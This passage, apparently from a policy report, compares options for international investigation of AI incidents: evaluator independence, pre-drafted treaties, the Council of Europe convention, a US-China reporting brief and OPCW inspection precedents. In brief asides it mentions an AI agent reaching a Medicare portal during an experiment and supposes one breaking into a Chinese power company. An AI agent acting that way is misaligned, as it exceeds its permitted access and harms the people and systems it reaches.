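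The evaluators' independence would depend on terms that the UK has not yet set. In an open letter in September, more than 100 AI experts said embedded evaluators should have the same access as senior employees and full editorial control. They also said that no payment should depend on the evaluators' findings and that companies should not be able to retaliate against them. Under these conditions, OpenAI could not have redacted METR's report. Liam Byrne, a member of the committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on its use of AI for safety.

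The compact also sets no deadline or threshold for reporting and names no office to receive the reports. By contrast, a British bill promoted in the same government announcement would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could fill some of these gaps.

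The G20's main advantage is that it includes both the United States and China, but its agreements are not legally binding and most countries are not members. In the methotrexate case, Singapore would have no seat, while Kenya and Finland would be represented only through the African Union and the EU. The UK is putting this international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail, British investigators could have no legal right of access even to companies in London.

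### Treaty texts drafted before a crisis

Researchers at Chatham House, a think tank in London, doubt that governments will agree to anything enforceable under normal conditions. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate by itself, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The researchers expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes the consequences of doing nothing too serious.

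A crisis leaves little time for negotiation, so one proposal is for governments to draft treaty texts beforehand. Countries would agree in advance on the scope, the main duties and the general approach to compliance. The remaining provisions would be drafted as modules, and countries would choose the ones that fit the crisis. Existing institutions would enforce the agreement where possible. Countries could also agree on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, that would activate a protocol if crossed.

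One argument is that drafting is easier in calm conditions because a government can help write a text without promising to adopt it. It can therefore postpone the hardest disputes, over enforcement, cost and sovereignty, but these will return later in much worse conditions. For AI incidents, the hardest dispute is over access to evidence, and a draft that left it out would save little time.

Their main example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigeration, was ready years before countries adopted the amendment in Kigali in 2016. This is good evidence for preparing texts early, but not for relying on a crisis, since no sudden disaster forced the decision. The amendment also built on a treaty that already had members, money and working institutions.

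Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that many crises produce no lasting agreement. They compare the 2008 financial crisis with the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack. Crises lead to lasting rules most often when the problem is clear, the harm affects all major powers equally, experts have recognised authority and suitable institutions already exist. The AI incidents of 2026 did not meet all these conditions. The known harm was mostly minor and fell unevenly, and governments responded with reviews, declarations and plans for more talks.

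The proposal focuses more on stopping a crisis than on investigating it afterwards. It would give safety institutes formal mandates to respond to crises, and it suggests that the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. It does not specify who would obtain a developer's logs or publish the findings. Governments could add a module on these points now, before anyone knows whose company will be investigated, although the advantage of doing so is limited because everyone already expects most of the companies to be American or Chinese.

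### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty, its framework convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. The United States, the UK and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

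Article 25 requires countries that join to cooperate and, "as appropriate", to exchange relevant information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This includes information about risks that arise in research or in private companies. Each country must also report regularly to a conference of all the parties on how it applies the convention.

If Kenya and the United States both joined, Kenya could cite Article 25 when it asked what American officials knew about the model update. But the phrase "as appropriate" leaves the American government a lot of discretion, and the article sets no deadline. The convention creates no agency to receive urgent notices and gives nobody the right to examine a company's records.

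The convention also exempts activities that protect national security, as well as research on systems that are not yet available for use. The research exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers an experiment like the one that reached the Medicare portal.

The convention's members could later negotiate a more detailed protocol on incidents, which would probably be easier than writing a new treaty. Countries outside Europe can also join the convention.

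### Incident reports between the United States and China

The two countries with the most capable models may need an arrangement of their own. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated two-page brief, recommends voluntary, confidential reports between the two governments within 48 hours of an incident. Reports would go through existing secure contact points. Three kinds of harm would trigger one:

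- death or serious harm to more than one person;
- economic losses of more than $200,000;
- a serious breach of critical infrastructure, or disruption lasting more than an hour.

Each report would describe the model, the failure and its effects, whether the failure had been contained, and what would happen next. A joint working group of developers from both countries would review the reports. The brief does not give the group a right to visit a laboratory or demand logs.

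The best reason for such a system is to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials could easily mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick message from the US government might persuade them not to retaliate.

The details need work. The 48-hour deadline runs from the incident rather than its discovery, so OpenAI could not have met it for the Medicare breach. The financial threshold is low enough to produce many reports, yet a single death would not trigger one. The developers in the working group might also judge their own companies or learn a competitor's weaknesses. Independent specialists could review the reports instead and question the developers when necessary.

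Countries other than the United States and China would gain little from the proposal. If an American model caused patients in Kenya to be poisoned, the United States might inform China, but Kenya would have no right to a report. The system would therefore have to supplement a wider duty to notify.

### Research that rivals could share

A message that describes an attack as an accident is useful only if the other government believes it. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered which research could help rivals trust each other without exposing too much. They warn that joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or let one side plant a hidden weakness in shared software.

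The researchers conclude that verification mechanisms (ways to check a claim about an AI system) and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. Testing whether models could help build weapons is more sensitive because the tests can involve national security information. The researchers compared the risks of cooperation but did not try to measure its benefits, so their findings show what might be safe to share but not what would help most.

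Rival countries have cooperated like this before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. The Open Skies Treaty lets members fly surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, and the country being observed may inspect each aircraft to check that it carries only the agreed sensors.

For AI incidents, American and Chinese engineers could jointly write the software that seals an agent's logs against later changes. Each side could inspect the code and run it on its own computers without showing the other its models. After a break-in, investigators could check whether the logs had changed since the event, but they would still need a way to see the relevant part of them.

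### How the chemical weapons inspectorate gets access

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger powers than those in any of the AI proposals. It carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. Under Article IX, a member that suspects a violation can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

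The inspected country can still use a procedure called managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Officials may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment or limit a chemical analysis to checking whether certain substances are present. They must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.

Parts of this system would suit AI. A limited chemical analysis resembles a test in which the developer runs the investigators' prompts and returns only the error rate. But managed access also lets officials log off computers, which would make an AI inspection worthless. An AI treaty would have to guarantee access to specific logs and models and set rules on who could see them.

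Countries may also choose not to use the inspection powers a treaty gives them. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, possibly because governments feared damaging relations with the accused country or prompting a similar request in return.

The best-known investigations relied on consent instead. On 7 April 2018, an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held Syrian town. Syria invited the fact-finding mission that the OPCW had set up in 2014 with Syria's agreement. The team reached Damascus a week after the attack but could not enter Douma until 21 April, partly because a UN security team had come under fire there. The inspectors took samples, interviewed witnesses and sent material to approved laboratories.

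In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon, but its mandate did not allow it to say who. An earlier joint body of the OPCW and the UN could identify those responsible, but Russia had blocked its renewal in the Security Council in 2017. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW itself this power. A new team blamed the Syrian air force in January 2023, nearly five years after the attack, although Syria had refused to cooperate with it.

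The vote is an encouraging precedent for AI because it shows that a treaty's members can extend an inspectorate's mandate even when a powerful country objects. But a delay like the one at Douma could do more harm to an AI investigation. Traces of chlorine lasted for two weeks, whereas the temporary machine an AI agent ran on might be gone within hours. The Douma inspectors also mainly needed access to the place where the harm had happened. In the methotrexate case, inspectors would need access in the developer's country, which has much more to lose by agreeing.

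The investigation also led to a dispute like those over air accident reports. Leaked documents showed that an OPCW engineer had disagreed with the findings on how two gas cylinders reached the site. The OPCW defended its conclusions, but the leaks gave Syria and Russia an argument against the whole report. An AI inspectorate would be wise to publish technical dissents itself.

### Why the main developer countries might stay out

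Unlike a voluntary network, a treaty could oblige the United States to pass a law under which an American authority would obtain a developer's records for foreign safety investigators. That would close the gap Australia faced after the Medicare breach, but the United States would first have to join the treaty.

The United States can join a treaty only if two-thirds of the Senate approves. The Senate has never approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which most other countries signed in the 1980s. Even when the United States joins an inspection treaty, it may limit the inspections. Under a 1998 law, the president can refuse a chemical weapons inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate insisted that samples taken in the country stay there. A similar exception for AI could keep investigators from seeing most of what they needed.

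The US government can also restrict voluntary access. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the UK's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to Reuters. If a close ally needed permission to test models before release, an international agency would probably need permission to investigate them after an accident.

China has different reasons for staying out. Inspectors who could read training records might learn how to build a competing model, and the Chinese government would worry that some of them worked for foreign intelligence. A Chinese institute could host the tests to reduce these risks, but other countries would have to trust it.

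Ratification is also slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, after more than a decade of negotiations, and did not take effect until April 1997. Any AI model in use at the start of such a process would be obsolete by the end.

A narrower agreement can take effect much faster. The nuclear notification convention took effect a month after countries adopted it in 1986, partly because it needed only three of them to join. Governments could therefore begin with duties to notify affected countries and preserve evidence, and negotiate rights of access separately. Neither duty requires a developer to reveal its model.

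### Starting with a small group

Countries that want stronger rules could also begin without the United States and China. Opponents of landmines did this in 1997, when they agreed on a ban that neither country joined. Members of that treaty could carry out its main duty by destroying their own mines, but members of an AI treaty would need evidence from companies based in countries outside it.

The group would still have some leverage if it included a large market. Suppose Australia, the EU, Kenya, Singapore and the UK agreed to investigate together. Their agreement could include the confidentiality arrangement the EU AI Office needs before it can share developers' documents with foreign regulators. Kenya could then receive evidence it could not have obtained alone, provided its investigators qualified as a regulator and EU law allowed them to use the evidence for safety.

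The members could also set up contact points among themselves, agree who leads an investigation and preserve each other's evidence. In the methotrexate case, two of the four countries would be members, and Finland would take part through the EU. Investigators could examine the Singaporean firm's instructions and the Finnish servers under the agreement, and might find the cause there. If the evidence pointed to the model update, they would have to rely on the EU's powers or the American company's goodwill.

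A developer might respond by withdrawing from the members' markets, although leaving the EU would be expensive. The American government could also threaten trade measures to defend its companies. A group with several large economies could resist these pressures better than Kenya or Singapore could alone, but its members would have to agree in advance to support one another.

Small groups can also write rules that suit themselves and expect everyone else to accept them later. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion on AI. The founders could reserve places for countries with few AI specialists and pay to train their investigators. They could also let non-members that accepted the rules on evidence and secrecy join a single investigation. The United States could then take part in the methotrexate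 inquiry without ratifying anything, much as Russia and Australia joined the MH17 investigation by supplying information and help.
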